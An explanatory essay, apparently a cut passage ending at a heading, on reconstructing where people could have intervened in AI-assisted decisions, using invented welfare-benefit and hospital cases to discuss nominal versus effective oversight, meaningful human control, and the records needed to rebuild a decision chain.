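# Reconstructing where people could have intervened in AI-assisted decisions, and where that capacity was lost

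## What is being reconstructed, and why?

Reconstructing an AI-assisted decision means working backwards from a harm to find where a person could have corrected, overridden or stopped the decision, and where that was no longer possible. Auditors, ombudsmen, safety boards and courts all do some version of this for recommendations that a person reviews before they take effect. They now also have to do it for AI agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal with few or no human approvals in between.

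In an invented example, a city welfare office uses software that reads payroll records and recommends whether to continue each recipient's housing benefit. One recipient, who works part time, gets two wage payments in the same calendar month because her employer paid the previous month's wages late. The software adds the two together, puts her income above the legal limit and recommends stopping the benefit. A caseworker opens the file, sees the recommendation and a risk score, and clicks "approve". The recommendation is wrong because the woman's monthly earnings never passed the limit. An appeal officer restores the payments eleven weeks later, after she has lost her flat.

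The decision chain is the sequence of human choices and machine steps, from design to effect, that produced this outcome. In the design stage, the provider (the company that supplies the software) specified and built the software. An engineer chose to count wages by the date of payment instead of the period of work, and a designer left the payroll entries off the caseworker's screen. In the deployment stage, the deployer, here the welfare office, bought and configured the software, assigned staff and set the rules for its use. Managers set a quota of sixty files a day and dropped an older rule that a caseworker must phone a recipient before stopping a payment. The interaction stage is the handling of this one file, from the arrival of the payroll data to the appeal.

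Every stage contains intervention points, moments when a person could, at least on paper, have changed, stopped or reversed what followed. This case had eight. The engineer could have counted differently, a tester could have tried the software on late wages, a procurement officer could have insisted on seeing the payroll entries, and a manager could have kept the phone call. The employer could have corrected the record. The caseworker, whose click everyone will ask about, could have rejected the recommendation. After that, a payments clerk could have queried the stop, and the appeal officer could have acted in the first week.

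### Forms of intervention

Researchers disagree about how much the word "intervention" should cover. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses it narrowly to mean that a person changes how an automated process behaves for a limited time or in a single case, and then the process resumes. For example, a driver halts an automatic parking manoeuvre while a group of preschoolers walks past. For decisions about individual cases, the person may reject the result, modify it, or change the data, thresholds or rules for that case. Herrmann calls a lasting change to the AI system "reconfiguration" rather than intervention. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use the word much more broadly, for actions ranging from correcting an output and halting a process to retraining or redesigning the system.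 They assign these actions to different people: an operator working in real time, developers who watch performance over many cases, and compliance officers who enforce rules and contracts.

An investigator needs the wider list because no caseworker could have repaired the wage-counting rule. Herrmann's distinction is still useful, though. A caseworker who overrides fifty wrong recommendations in a month helps fifty people but leaves the rule unchanged, and Herrmann remarks that when users have to intervene repeatedly, it would be better to replace or reconfigure the system. A long run of identical overrides is therefore a reason for an investigator to look beyond the caseworker to whoever could have changed the rule.

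Five forms cover most of what a person can do along the chain:

| Form of intervention | In the housing case | Who could have done it | Latest useful moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the system | Count wages by period of work | The provider's engineers, at the office's request | Before the software assessed the file |
| Correcting an input | Mark the second payment as late wages | The employer, the recipient or the caseworker | Before the software calculated her income |
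| Overriding an output | Reject the recommendation | The caseworker | Before approval |
| Stopping an action | Hold the instruction to end payments | A payments clerk or supervisor | Before the next payment fell due |
| Undoing an effect | Restore the benefit with arrears | The appeal officer | Before the landlord ended the lease |

In this scheme, a person overrides an AI output by rejecting or replacing it before it takes effect. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that a person may intervene by delegating the matter to someone else. Delegation moves the intervention point to that other person, so the investigator has to trace it there. The forms of intervention in the later rows tend to repair less. For example, paying the arrears in week eleven did not give the woman her flat back.

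### Nominal and effective intervention points

The caseworker had sixty files to review in an eight-hour day, or eight minutes for each, and could not see the payroll entries. Suppose that rejecting a recommendation also required a supervisor's signature. The "reject" button existed and was described in the office's manual, but it was only a nominal intervention point, one that exists in a rule or an interface but that the person cannot use in practice. At an effective intervention point, the person has the information, authority, time, skill and means to change the outcome. Researchers have described these conditions in some detail, and each needs to be tested separately. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to prevent it.

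This is why "was there a human in the loop?" is a weak question. In the housing case the answer is yes, but it would also be yes if the caseworker had had an hour, the full payroll record and full discretion. The question also covers only one point in the chain, leaving seven others unexamined.

There is also an economic reason to expect some review steps to be nominal. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) discusses a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places that have no senior pathologist. Matthias rejects the obvious remedy of having a human expert verify each diagnosis, because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available. That argument is too strong for a welfare office, which does employ caseworkers, and a second reader can be useful even when the first is good. But a weaker version applies. If the office bought the software to spend less time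 on each file, a review thorough enough to catch the late-wages error would reduce the saving that justified the purchase.

Intervention points can also change. The phone call was probably an effective one, since a single question about the double payment would have cleared the matter up, but a manager abolished the call. Such a change is a loss of intervention capacity, whether someone chose it or it happened gradually. An investigator who records only that the caseworker approved the file will miss it.

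### Blame at the end of the chain

Without a reconstruction, blame tends to fall on whoever handled the decision last. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation rather than the person.

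Elish's fullest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident primarily to human error in a front-page headline. Elish does not deny that the operators made things worse, but she objects that this account left out the people who designed the control room, the managers who had put up with clogging filters for weeks, and the regulators who had neglected valve maintenance.

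Formal rules can also assign a system's failure to its human operator. In the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the crew, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as the pilot gets a specified amount of time to take over. The rules don't recognize a failure in the handover itself, so only the pilot can be said to have malfunctioned. A welfare office can create the same effect with one line in its manual saying that the caseworker makes the final decision.

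Elish draws on a handful of well-known accidents, mostly American, and the press coverage of them. She is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and her work does not establish how often crumple zones form. She also includes a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Both the press and the plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already assigned fault after months of inquiry. From this Elish infers that crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a highly publicised event. If she is right, much depends on whether anyone reconstructs the chain of events before the public settles on whom to blame. In any given case, "moral crumple zone" is a hypothesis that a reconstruction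 may refute, since some reviewers did have the information and the time but did not look.

Blaming the computer, as in "the system made a mistake", cuts the inquiry short in the same way. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits a 1996 paper by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who observed that once people have found one explanation for an error, they tend to underestimate the part other people played.

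### Many hands, and the claim that nobody had control

Looking past the caseworker is difficult in a different way, because many people each contributed a little and most of them acted defensibly. Counting wages by payment date, for example, is simple and easy to audit, and quotas are ordinary management. Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands, and Cooper and colleagues set out the four levels at which she saw it operate. Companies develop software without any one person being responsible for all the decisions. Separate groups of engineers write separate modules, often on top of code from outsiders. The finished system depends on other systems, which may be unreliable. Hardware can also fail, and its faults can be hard to tell from faults in the code.

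Machine learning increases the number of people involved in a decision. One group frames the problem and picks the data, another chooses and trains the model, and a third monitors it in use. Many developers also start from a large company's general-purpose model, so one component of their system is already the work of many people. A bias in the first dataset may grow as later teams select among models. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can meet rather than a barrier to knowledge, and reconstruction depends on a similar assumption.

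Matthias makes the more radical claim that nobody has enough control over some machines' actions to assume responsibility for them. He argues that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator by specifying in a manual what the machine will do. This fails when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because it no longer follows rules that anybody wrote down. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive for half an hour and makes him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the operator did nothing wrong. Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for such cases.

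In a case like the housing one, less of the gap survives than the argument suggests, for two reasons. First, Matthias's examples lean on systems that change themselves during use, whereas most machine-learning systems run on a model fixed at the end of training, as Leslie (2019) points out in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*. Such a model can still surprise its makers, but it remains the model they tested. Second, the gap concerns control over a particular output, and people had ample control over other things, such as whether to buy the software, what to show the caseworker, and whether to keep the phone call. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the lift's manufacturer might answer for selling it without adequate warnings, though he doubts that a safer alternative would always have been available. Some philosophers go further and hold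 that harms from AI involve too many responsible people, not too few. Reconstructing the chain can at least give the dispute a firmer factual basis in a given case, by listing who could have done what, and when.

### Safeguards beforehand, explanations afterwards

In his guide for the British public sector, Leslie distinguishes anticipatory accountability, for the choices a project team makes before a system produces its outcomes, from remedial accountability, for the justifications and corrections that come after. He gives priority to the first and calls the second a necessary fallback. Reconstruction is part of remedial accountability. It uses records from the earlier work but treats them as claims to check. Gaube and colleagues, for instance, offer a template in which an organisation writes down who oversees an AI system, with what authority and by what procedure. When they applied it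 to hiring, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two designated overseers. Such a document shows who was supposed to be able to intervene, but the investigator still has to find out whether they could.

The prospect of a later reconstruction can also change how an organisation acts beforehand. In political theory, an actor is accountable to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament, when the forum can demand information, debate it with the actor and impose a sanction. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) adopts this definition and cites the political scientist Mark Bovens for the observation that actors who expect scrutiny adjust their policies in advance. A welfare office has a reason to keep the phone call if it knows an investigator may later ask why it was dropped.

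A reconstruction also differs from an explanation of the model's output. In the housing case, explanation tools would probably have correctly identified the income figure as the main influence on the recommendation, which would help by sending the investigator to the payroll record. They would not show who could have corrected the record or who took it off the screen. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues more generally that methods that explain a model after the fact show which inputs influenced a prediction but not where responsibility lies. He adds that their results can change markedly with small changes in the input, so an investigator should treat even the influences they identify with some care. His proposed system, which reasons through an explicit network of probabilities that people can inspect and challenge, would give the investigator a better trace of the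 software's reasoning, but that trace would still not include the quota or the missing phone call.

The methods for filling in the rest come from several fields. Accident investigators look above the operator to management, regulators and government, a layered view that the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen set out in 1997. Human factors research, much of it on aviation, nuclear power and industrial plants, provides decades of findings on how well people monitor automation and take over from it. Record-keeping and audit provide logs and documents, causal analysis provides ways to test a counterfactual (a claim about what would have happened if one thing in the chain had been different), and law helps establish who owed what to whom. No single established procedure seems to combine these methods, so investigators borrow and adapt them. They don't always fit AI-assisted decisions well, because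 an aircraft accident usually unfolds in minutes and leaves wreckage, while the housing case took years to develop and left a few database entries and a form letter.

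## What makes a point in the chain a real chance to intervene?

Researchers have approached this question in two ways. Philosophers asked when people are in control of a whole system, looking first at weapons. Psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists asked when a person watching a system can reduce its risks. An investigator needs the philosophers' conditions to help find the people in the chain who mattered, and the other group's conditions to help check what each of them could do at a given moment.

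### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Governments and campaigners adopted it before anyone had a detailed theory of it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave the philosophical account that much later work builds on, but *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that the phrase still has no universally accepted definition.

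They first argue that a person can be present in a process without controlling it. She may be able to influence one part of the process but not the parts that matter more morally. She may have too little information or too few options, as when her job is to press a button whenever a light goes on. She may also misjudge what the system can do.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt their conditions from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person controls an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, which gives them two conditions, tracking and tracing.

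A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Its behaviour would have changed to match if the relevant facts or reasons had been different. One of their examples is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It gave good results, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The housing software had a similar fault. The office's reason for stopping a benefit was that someone earned too much, but the software responded to payment dates. These usually give the same answer, but they didn't for this woman.

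The definition leaves open whose reasons count, and they may be a designer's or a legislator's rather than the operator's. They may also be bad reasons. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon tracks her reasons, and she is culpable. Different reasons can also apply over different periods. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) takes from the philosopher Mecacci the example of a self-driving car that slows, merges and yields perfectly but doesn't account for the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that sometimes the reasons don't favour any single course of action. In such a case, an investigator may find no single correct decision that a reviewer should have made instead.

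Tracing requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be incapable at the moment of the crash but is responsible because he chose earlier to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to several people. A pilot should check before take-off whether the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency, and designers should make that check possible. In the housing case, an investigator would ask whether anyone at the office could have discovered, before the first file arrived, that caseworkers would not see the payroll entries.

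### What the person at the point needs

Tracking and tracing describe a system and the people around it, but they do not settle whether a particular caseworker could have acted on a particular file. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to answering that question. It treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and names four conditions a person must meet to do it: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

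Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch lacks it, as does someone who has only "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a review decision that the workplace ignores by default. An option is still real if using it would be very disruptive, even if it would halt an entire production line. Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not necessarily everything, about what the system is doing, what the risk is and which action would reduce it.

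A person has self-control if she can decide on any of the available actions and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep can remove this ability, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, as watching a fleet of driverless cars might be. She also needs fitting intentions, because someone with the other three could still misuse them. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overturns its high rankings of applicants of colour.

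According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk. On this account, a reviewer who lacked any of the three was not morally responsible for failing to reduce it, whatever was written in the manual. They warn against treating this as a legal definition. They also show how an organisation can weaken these conditions without changing the controls. For example, if reviewers must file a report after every override, a reviewer who can't yet explain what is wrong with an output may let it stand.

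Gaube and colleagues instead separate the overseer's capability from the feasibility of the intervention. Capability includes authority, skill, willingness, awareness of the situation and, where several people share the work, coordination. Feasibility depends on whether an action is available, applies to the situation and addresses the risk, and on the effort, expense or reputational harm it would involve. A senior radiologist may be capable of correcting an AI reading of a head scan but have no feasible way to recheck every scan from a busy night.

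They also break information down into three steps: a cue has to be available, and the person has to notice it and then interpret it correctly. The diagnosis depends on which step failed. The housing caseworker's screen did not show the payroll entries, so training her to read them would have achieved nothing.

People looking back on an event may not separate these conditions. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on human oversight involving a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. A reviewer who tells an investigator "I didn't understand what was happening" may therefore be describing a lack of options as well as information. The investigator should check for both using other evidence.

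### Why two people "in the loop" can have different influence

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify people's positions by what happens if they do nothing. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process reaches a decision by itself but she can prevent, change or override it. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

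On a well-known scale of automation levels published in 2000, a computer at level five carries out a suggestion only if a human approves it, while a computer at level six goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. If the reviewer leaves her desk for an hour, the decision waits at level five but may go through at level six. An investigator therefore has to interpret inaction differently at each level. If approval was required, a decision that took effect means that someone approved it or that the approval control failed. If the reviewer could only veto, the fact that the decision took effect is no evidence that anyone saw it.

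Whether someone has a real chance to intervene also depends on timing. Some people on the loop watch live and can change the decision in front of them. Others review logs every week, which can improve later decisions but not the ones already made. Others set limits before the system runs. Baum and Laux count a review that happens hours later as live if the organisation holds the decisions back until the review is finished.

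Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, look instead at how much a person can shape the output. They model the human as an oracle, which in computability theory is an outside source that a program consults during a calculation. The program asks a "real query" only if it can branch at that point and the branches can lead to more than one output. An emergency stop does not count as an output. They distinguish three arrangements, where *x* is the input and *f* stands for the human's answers:

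- In **trivial monitoring** the program asks no real queries. If it finishes, *x* leads to the same output whatever *f* is, and the person can only let it finish or stop it.
- In an **endpoint action** it asks exactly one, at the end. The program prepares some material *h*(*x*), and the person's answer, *f*(*h*(*x*)), is the output.
- In **involved interaction** it asks more than one, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and later questions can depend on earlier answers.

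Their example is a route planner. A driver who can only accept or reject a single route is doing trivial monitoring. If the planner offers the fastest and the most fuel-efficient routes, her choice is an endpoint action. If it asks when she is travelling and what she needs to bring, and perhaps then suggests the train, the interaction is involved.

The two schemes can classify the same person differently. A housing benefit stops only if the caseworker clicks to approve it, so under Baum and Laux's scheme she is in the loop. But she can only accept or reject one recommendation. Chiodo and colleagues would class this as trivial monitoring, which they equate with being on the loop. Both classifications are informative, because she could block a wrong decision but could not produce a corrected one. "Trivial" is an unfortunate word, since blocking the decision was all the recipient needed, and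 Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that a stop can be crucial for safety. They favour involved interaction because it gives people more opportunities to catch problems, but by their own argument it also makes the process harder to predict and explain, and therefore harder to reconstruct later.

Neither scheme shows whether the person could use her position well. As Baum and Laux note, someone who must click "approve" every time but exercises no judgement is in the loop and still provides no oversight.

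### Six questions

An investigator can combine these accounts into six questions about a particular person at a particular moment:

1. Was there an action the person could take?
2. Did the person have the information to see that it was needed?
3. Did the person have the authority to take it?
4. Was there enough time?
5. Did the person have the skill to judge the situation and carry the action out?
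6. Would the action have taken effect?

This section divides causal power into questions about availability, authority and effect, because each can fail separately. There may be a button that only a supervisor is allowed to press, or one that anyone can press but that has no effect. Epistemic access is divided into questions about information and skill, since a person can have the right figures on the screen and not know what they mean. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that undermines the other conditions. This section asks about it separately because an investigator can often establish how many minutes someone had more easily than what she understood.

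The investigator should look for available actions beyond "accept" and "reject". Herrmann's taxonomy also includes experimenting with a change to see its effect, changing how the system will treat certain future cases, and intervening in several cases that depend on one another. In his example of experimenting, a plant operator who doubts a warning that a pump is about to fail can raise the threshold for tolerable pressure fluctuations and check whether earlier, correct warnings would still have appeared. Actions outside the software, such as making a phone call, also count.

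The question about effect is whether the person's action would have gone through. Liu and Xu argue that a physician who disputes an AI diagnosis needs a way to change it, and that the changed result must then be implemented. If an algorithm overrules her change, she has no meaningful control. Whether the action would also have prevented the harm is a separate counterfactual question.

The list deliberately leaves out fitting intentions, because the six questions establish whether a person could have intervened, and her intentions bear on whether she would have. If all six answers are yes and she did nothing, she had a real chance to intervene, and the investigator then has to find out why she didn't take it. She may have been unwilling, but capable reviewers also miss errors. The list also has no separate question about self-control, so the investigator should answer the questions about time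 and skill for the actual person at the end of that shift, not for the person in the job description.

### One hospital alert

In another invented case, a hospital uses software to set how often nurses check each patient. At 2.00 one night it rates a woman recovering from abdominal surgery as low risk and sends an alert that her checks will go from hourly to four-hourly at 2.10 unless a doctor cancels the change. The rating depends heavily on heart rate, but the woman takes a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, so her pulse stays steady while she bleeds internally. Nobody cancels the change, and a nurse finds her in shock at 6.00.

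The alert gives the doctor a veto, so he is on the loop. At least two other people also had something they could have done:

| Question | Nurse: keep checking hourly anyway | Night doctor: cancel the change | Head of surgery: require approval for such changes, six months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action available? | Yes, by walking to the bed | Yes, a button on his phone | Yes, a setting in the software |
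| Information? | Partly: she had given the beta blocker, but the alert showed only the rating | No: the alert showed a bed number and the new schedule | Yes: the provider's manual warned about drugs that slow the heart |
| Authority? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time? | Barely, with twelve patients | No: he was resuscitating someone on another floor | Yes, several weeks |
| Skill? | Doubtful: nobody had taught her how the rating worked | Yes | Yes |
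| Effect? | Yes | For fifteen minutes, until the software recalculated the rating | Yes |

The cancel button was only a nominal intervention point, though the hospital would probably cite it as its safeguard. Each of three problems was enough to make it nominal: the doctor lacked the information, he lacked the time, and his cancellation would not have lasted.

The nurse's case is harder to judge. She could have kept checking every hour, which was inconvenient but possible, so this was more than a pseudo-option, but she had little reason to do it. A nurse who knew that the rating relied on heart rate might have seen the problem at once, so the investigator needs to find out what she knew. Long use of the software could also have affected her judgement. Baum and Laux describe a clinician overseeing an early-warning system in intensive care whose own sense of which patients are in danger has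 come to depend on the system's models. Even an experienced clinician in that position is a weaker independent check.

Of the intervention points in the table, only the head of surgery's was clearly effective. If the software had needed a doctor's approval, the hourly checks would have continued until the doctor was free to look.

### Yes or no, or a matter of degree?

A test is hard to apply when the answer is "partly", "barely" or "doubtful". Sterz and colleagues accept that effectiveness comes in degrees. They allow people to call an overseer "effective" if the overseer is effective enough for the context, but they leave open how much is enough. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* likewise describes tracking values that rise as a system responds better to its controllers' reasons. Baum and Laux require an overseer to be able to reduce risks "substantially",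 but concede that there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

The conditions also depend on one another. For example, how much time is enough varies with the person's experience and information. An experienced doctor with the drug chart might need thirty seconds to see that the rating was unreliable, while a junior doctor without the chart might need far longer than ten minutes. But extra time and information can't make up for some failures, such as software that discards the doctor's cancellation.

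It seems best, then, to conclude that a person had no real chance to intervene if any one condition was completely absent, and to treat everything above that as a matter of degree. An investigator can report how far the person met each condition and separately explain where she draws the line and why. Someone who would draw it elsewhere, such as a court applying a legal standard of meaningful human involvement, can then reuse her findings.

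### Does a distant designer satisfy tracing too easily?

Tracing requires only one suitable person, who may be someone who helped design the system. A well-informed engineer might therefore seem to satisfy it for a hospital where nobody on duty could do anything. *Meaningful human control* (2021) restates the condition but still requires only one person "who designs or interacts with the system". An expert quoted in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* took this permissive view, arguing that meaningful human control is present if either the operator or the robot's designer can influence the situation in a meaningful way, and that the operator need not be the one who has it.

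The condition is stricter than this suggests, because one person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody satisfies tracing, because the knowledge and the sense of responsibility belong to different people in the chain. By the same reasoning, an engineer who knew about the beta blocker problem but considered patient safety the hospital's responsibility would not satisfy it either.

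Tracing requires more than understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that it requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to take active steps to prevent unwanted outcomes. Discussing the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018, Kozlovski argues that arbitrarily naming the safety driver or a software engineer as the responsible person would not achieve tracing. That person needs suitable training, and the system must make it feasible to act on the responsibility. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* includes "the ability to act" in the condition. The framework remains quite vague. Kozlovski notes that "understanding" a system could mean knowing how it typically behaves or having expert knowledge of its inner logic, and that the framework leaves this open to fit different settings.

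These replies answer the objection if tracing is a condition on the whole system, but they do not make tracing a test of an intervention point. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven never claimed that control requires someone close to the event. They suggest, for instance, that a driverless car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if road planners give it a separate lane. A system can therefore meet both of their conditions even though nobody could have stopped a particular decision at the time. The provider's engineer may have understood the rating perfectly, but she could not have cancelled anything at 2.05. Her chance to intervene came during the design stage, so the investigator should ask her the six questions about that stage.

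## What records are needed to rebuild the chain?

For most of the six questions, an investigator depends on records that people kept at the time, often for another purpose such as billing, debugging or security. She can test today whether a hospital's cancel button works, but she cannot see the doctor's phone as it was at 2.05 that night.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, use English administrative law as the basis for their account of which records to keep. A court reviewing a public body's decision generally examines the process rather than whether the outcome was right. It checks, for instance, whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, got the facts right, and made the decision herself instead of handing it to someone else. Courts can do this even though officials have no general duty to give reasons. Cobbe and colleagues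 argue that people can review an automated decision in much the same way, mostly without understanding how the model works internally, if the organisation has recorded what its staff and systems did at each step. They call such a process "reviewable".

### What to keep from each stage

Their framework has twelve steps, from procurement to disclosure. Regrouped by the three stages of the decision chain, and applied to the housing case, the main records are:

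| Stage | Records to keep | What they could settle in the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Specification, data sources, alternatives the engineers rejected, test results, known limits | Whether anyone knew that the software would misjudge late wages |
| Deployment | Contract, configuration, permissions, staffing, training, quotas, the procedure that the software replaced, and the date of every change | Who dropped the phone call, when and why |
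| Interaction (the system) | Model version, inputs, output, what the screen showed, the time of each event | Whether the office held the payroll entries but hid them from the caseworker |
| Interaction (the people) | Who opened the file, what they did, any reason they gave, calls and emails, later corrections | Whether the caseworker or the clerk had doubts |

Some of these records are easy to overlook. Cobbe and colleagues would keep a description of the process that the new system replaces, which in the housing case may be the only way to learn that caseworkers used to phone people. They would also record any proxy the developers chose and why. Their example is a grade average that stands in for a student's success, and the housing software used the payment date as a proxy for the month of work. An investigator can see this in the code, but without a note she can't tell whether an engineer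 considered the problem of late wages and dismissed it, or never thought of it. If he dismissed it, he had the information he needed to intervene.

Written procedures are a poor substitute for records of the case. Cobbe and colleagues insist that organisations record what occurs, because daily practice tends to differ from the official workflow. A hospital's procedure may require the night doctor to read every alert within ten minutes, but only a record of where he was will show that he was resuscitating someone on another floor when an alert came in.

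Organisations sometimes fail to keep these records because the people in charge don't think of organisational facts as relevant, which Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity". Contracts can also be an obstacle. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian case in which an applicant could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because a third party had supplied the system and intellectual property rights protected it. They recommend settling, at the time of purchase, the supplier's duty to provide information.

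Recording everything is also a poor solution, because it is expensive, exposes personal data and can overwhelm the people who have to read the records. Cobbe and colleagues want records that are relevant to whoever will review them, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. They offer a framework for choosing records but do not test whether it makes reviews better. They also point out that incomplete records can make a problem seem to lie in the wrong place. If the welfare office logs every click by its caseworkers but keeps no minutes of the meeting that set the quota, the caseworker will be the most visible person in the chain, which can create a moral crumple zone.

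### A provenance record for one decision

The records in the table come from different systems and departments, so an investigator has to connect them. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes doing this by following the data. Provenance is information about where data came from, what happened to it and where it went, and scientists use it to make their computations reproducible. Decision provenance applies these methods to accountability. It covers the chain of inputs that led to a decision, the decision itself and its later effects, along with the people and organisations involved.

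The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, publishes a common format for such records called PROV. It connects pieces of data to the activities that used or produced them, and to whoever was responsible for each activity. A short record of the housing decision, with invented figures and an income limit of €1,400 a month, might look like this:

| Time | Activity | Used | Produced | Responsible |
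|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April, 02.00.00 | Add up March wages | Payroll entries: €900 on 2 March, €900 on 31 March | Monthly income: €1,800 | Assessment software, version 4.2 |
| 02.00.01 | Compare with limit | Monthly income; limit of €1,400 | Recommendation to stop benefit; risk score | Assessment software, version 4.2 |
| 10.42.05 | Display file | Recommendation and risk score only | Screen layout 7 | Office's case system |
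| 10.46.50 | Approve | Recommendation | Approval | Caseworker 114 |
| 10.47.00 | Stop payments | Approval | Payment instruction | Office's payment system |

The investigator can read upwards from the last row to trace the stopped payments to two wage entries in the same month. She can also search forwards for every other recommendation that used two wage payments from one month, to find other people the office may have wronged. Singh and colleagues stress this second use because a single bad input, such as a faulty sensor reading, can affect many systems that have no obvious connection to it.

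The record does not show that the payment on 2 March was for work done in February. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes this as an inherent limit of decision records, since they preserve the data as the system received it, without checking it against its source. The investigator would need the woman's payslip or her employer's account to find the error.

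How an organisation captures provenance also affects what will be missing. With "disclosed" provenance, developers program an application to record certain events, so it misses anything they did not think of. "Observed" provenance comes from the underlying platform, such as the operating system, which records data flows whatever the application does. It is less likely to miss something, but the result can be enormous and hard to read. An office is most likely to lack the third row of the housing record, which shows what was on the screen, because software can work without anybody logging its layout. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021), which restates the idea, includes business processes and workflow states among the things worth capturing, and these could show whether a file was still waiting for approval when the payments stopped.

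Neither method captures what staff think or intend. Singh and colleagues accept that someone has to record this by hand. They also point out that the records need protection against tampering, because their contents may expose people to liability or clear them.

### Why inaction is hard to document

The caseworker had the file open for four minutes and forty-five seconds. She would have left the same five rows whether she spent that time weighing the recommendation before agreeing with it or talking to a colleague about something else.

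Human review is harder to reconstruct when the person can only veto a decision. A doctor who reads an alert and agrees with it may leave the same log as one who never saw it, because neither cancels anything. Agreement often leaves no entry, so a log of overrides shows when someone disagreed but almost nothing about how carefully people looked the rest of the time.

Solozobov proposes logging six things about each decision: its context, its logic, its connections to other systems, indicators of its quality, any human override, and the timing. A compulsory yes-or-no field records whether an override occurred. Yet he concedes that the record cannot distinguish a substantive human judgement from a ceremonial one. He also notes that some wrong decisions never generate any further paperwork, such as automated welfare suspensions that people have no accessible way to appeal. The woman's file would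 likewise have looked like a correct decision if she had not appealed.

An organisation can make inaction easier to interpret by logging separately when an alert was sent, when it reached the phone and when someone opened it. It can also require the doctor to choose "reviewed, no change" instead of treating silence as consent, and record which parts of a file a caseworker opened. These records are better at ruling out a careful review than at confirming one. An unopened alert is strong evidence that nobody read it on that device, and a file open for two seconds did not get a careful review. A file left open for longer, or a click on "reviewed", is much weaker evidence of attention, since people can click a compulsory button out of habit.

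Asking for a written reason may help, but the office should ask for one both when a caseworker agrees with the output and when she disagrees. If only disagreement requires a reason, a reviewer may let an output stand to avoid writing the report, a problem Sterz and colleagues described. Closer monitoring, such as tracking where people look, would add evidence but burden the staff. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites research by Chappidi and colleagues in which record-keeping for accountability changed how people worked, raised worries about surveillance and met resistance.

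### A recorder for handovers in automated cars

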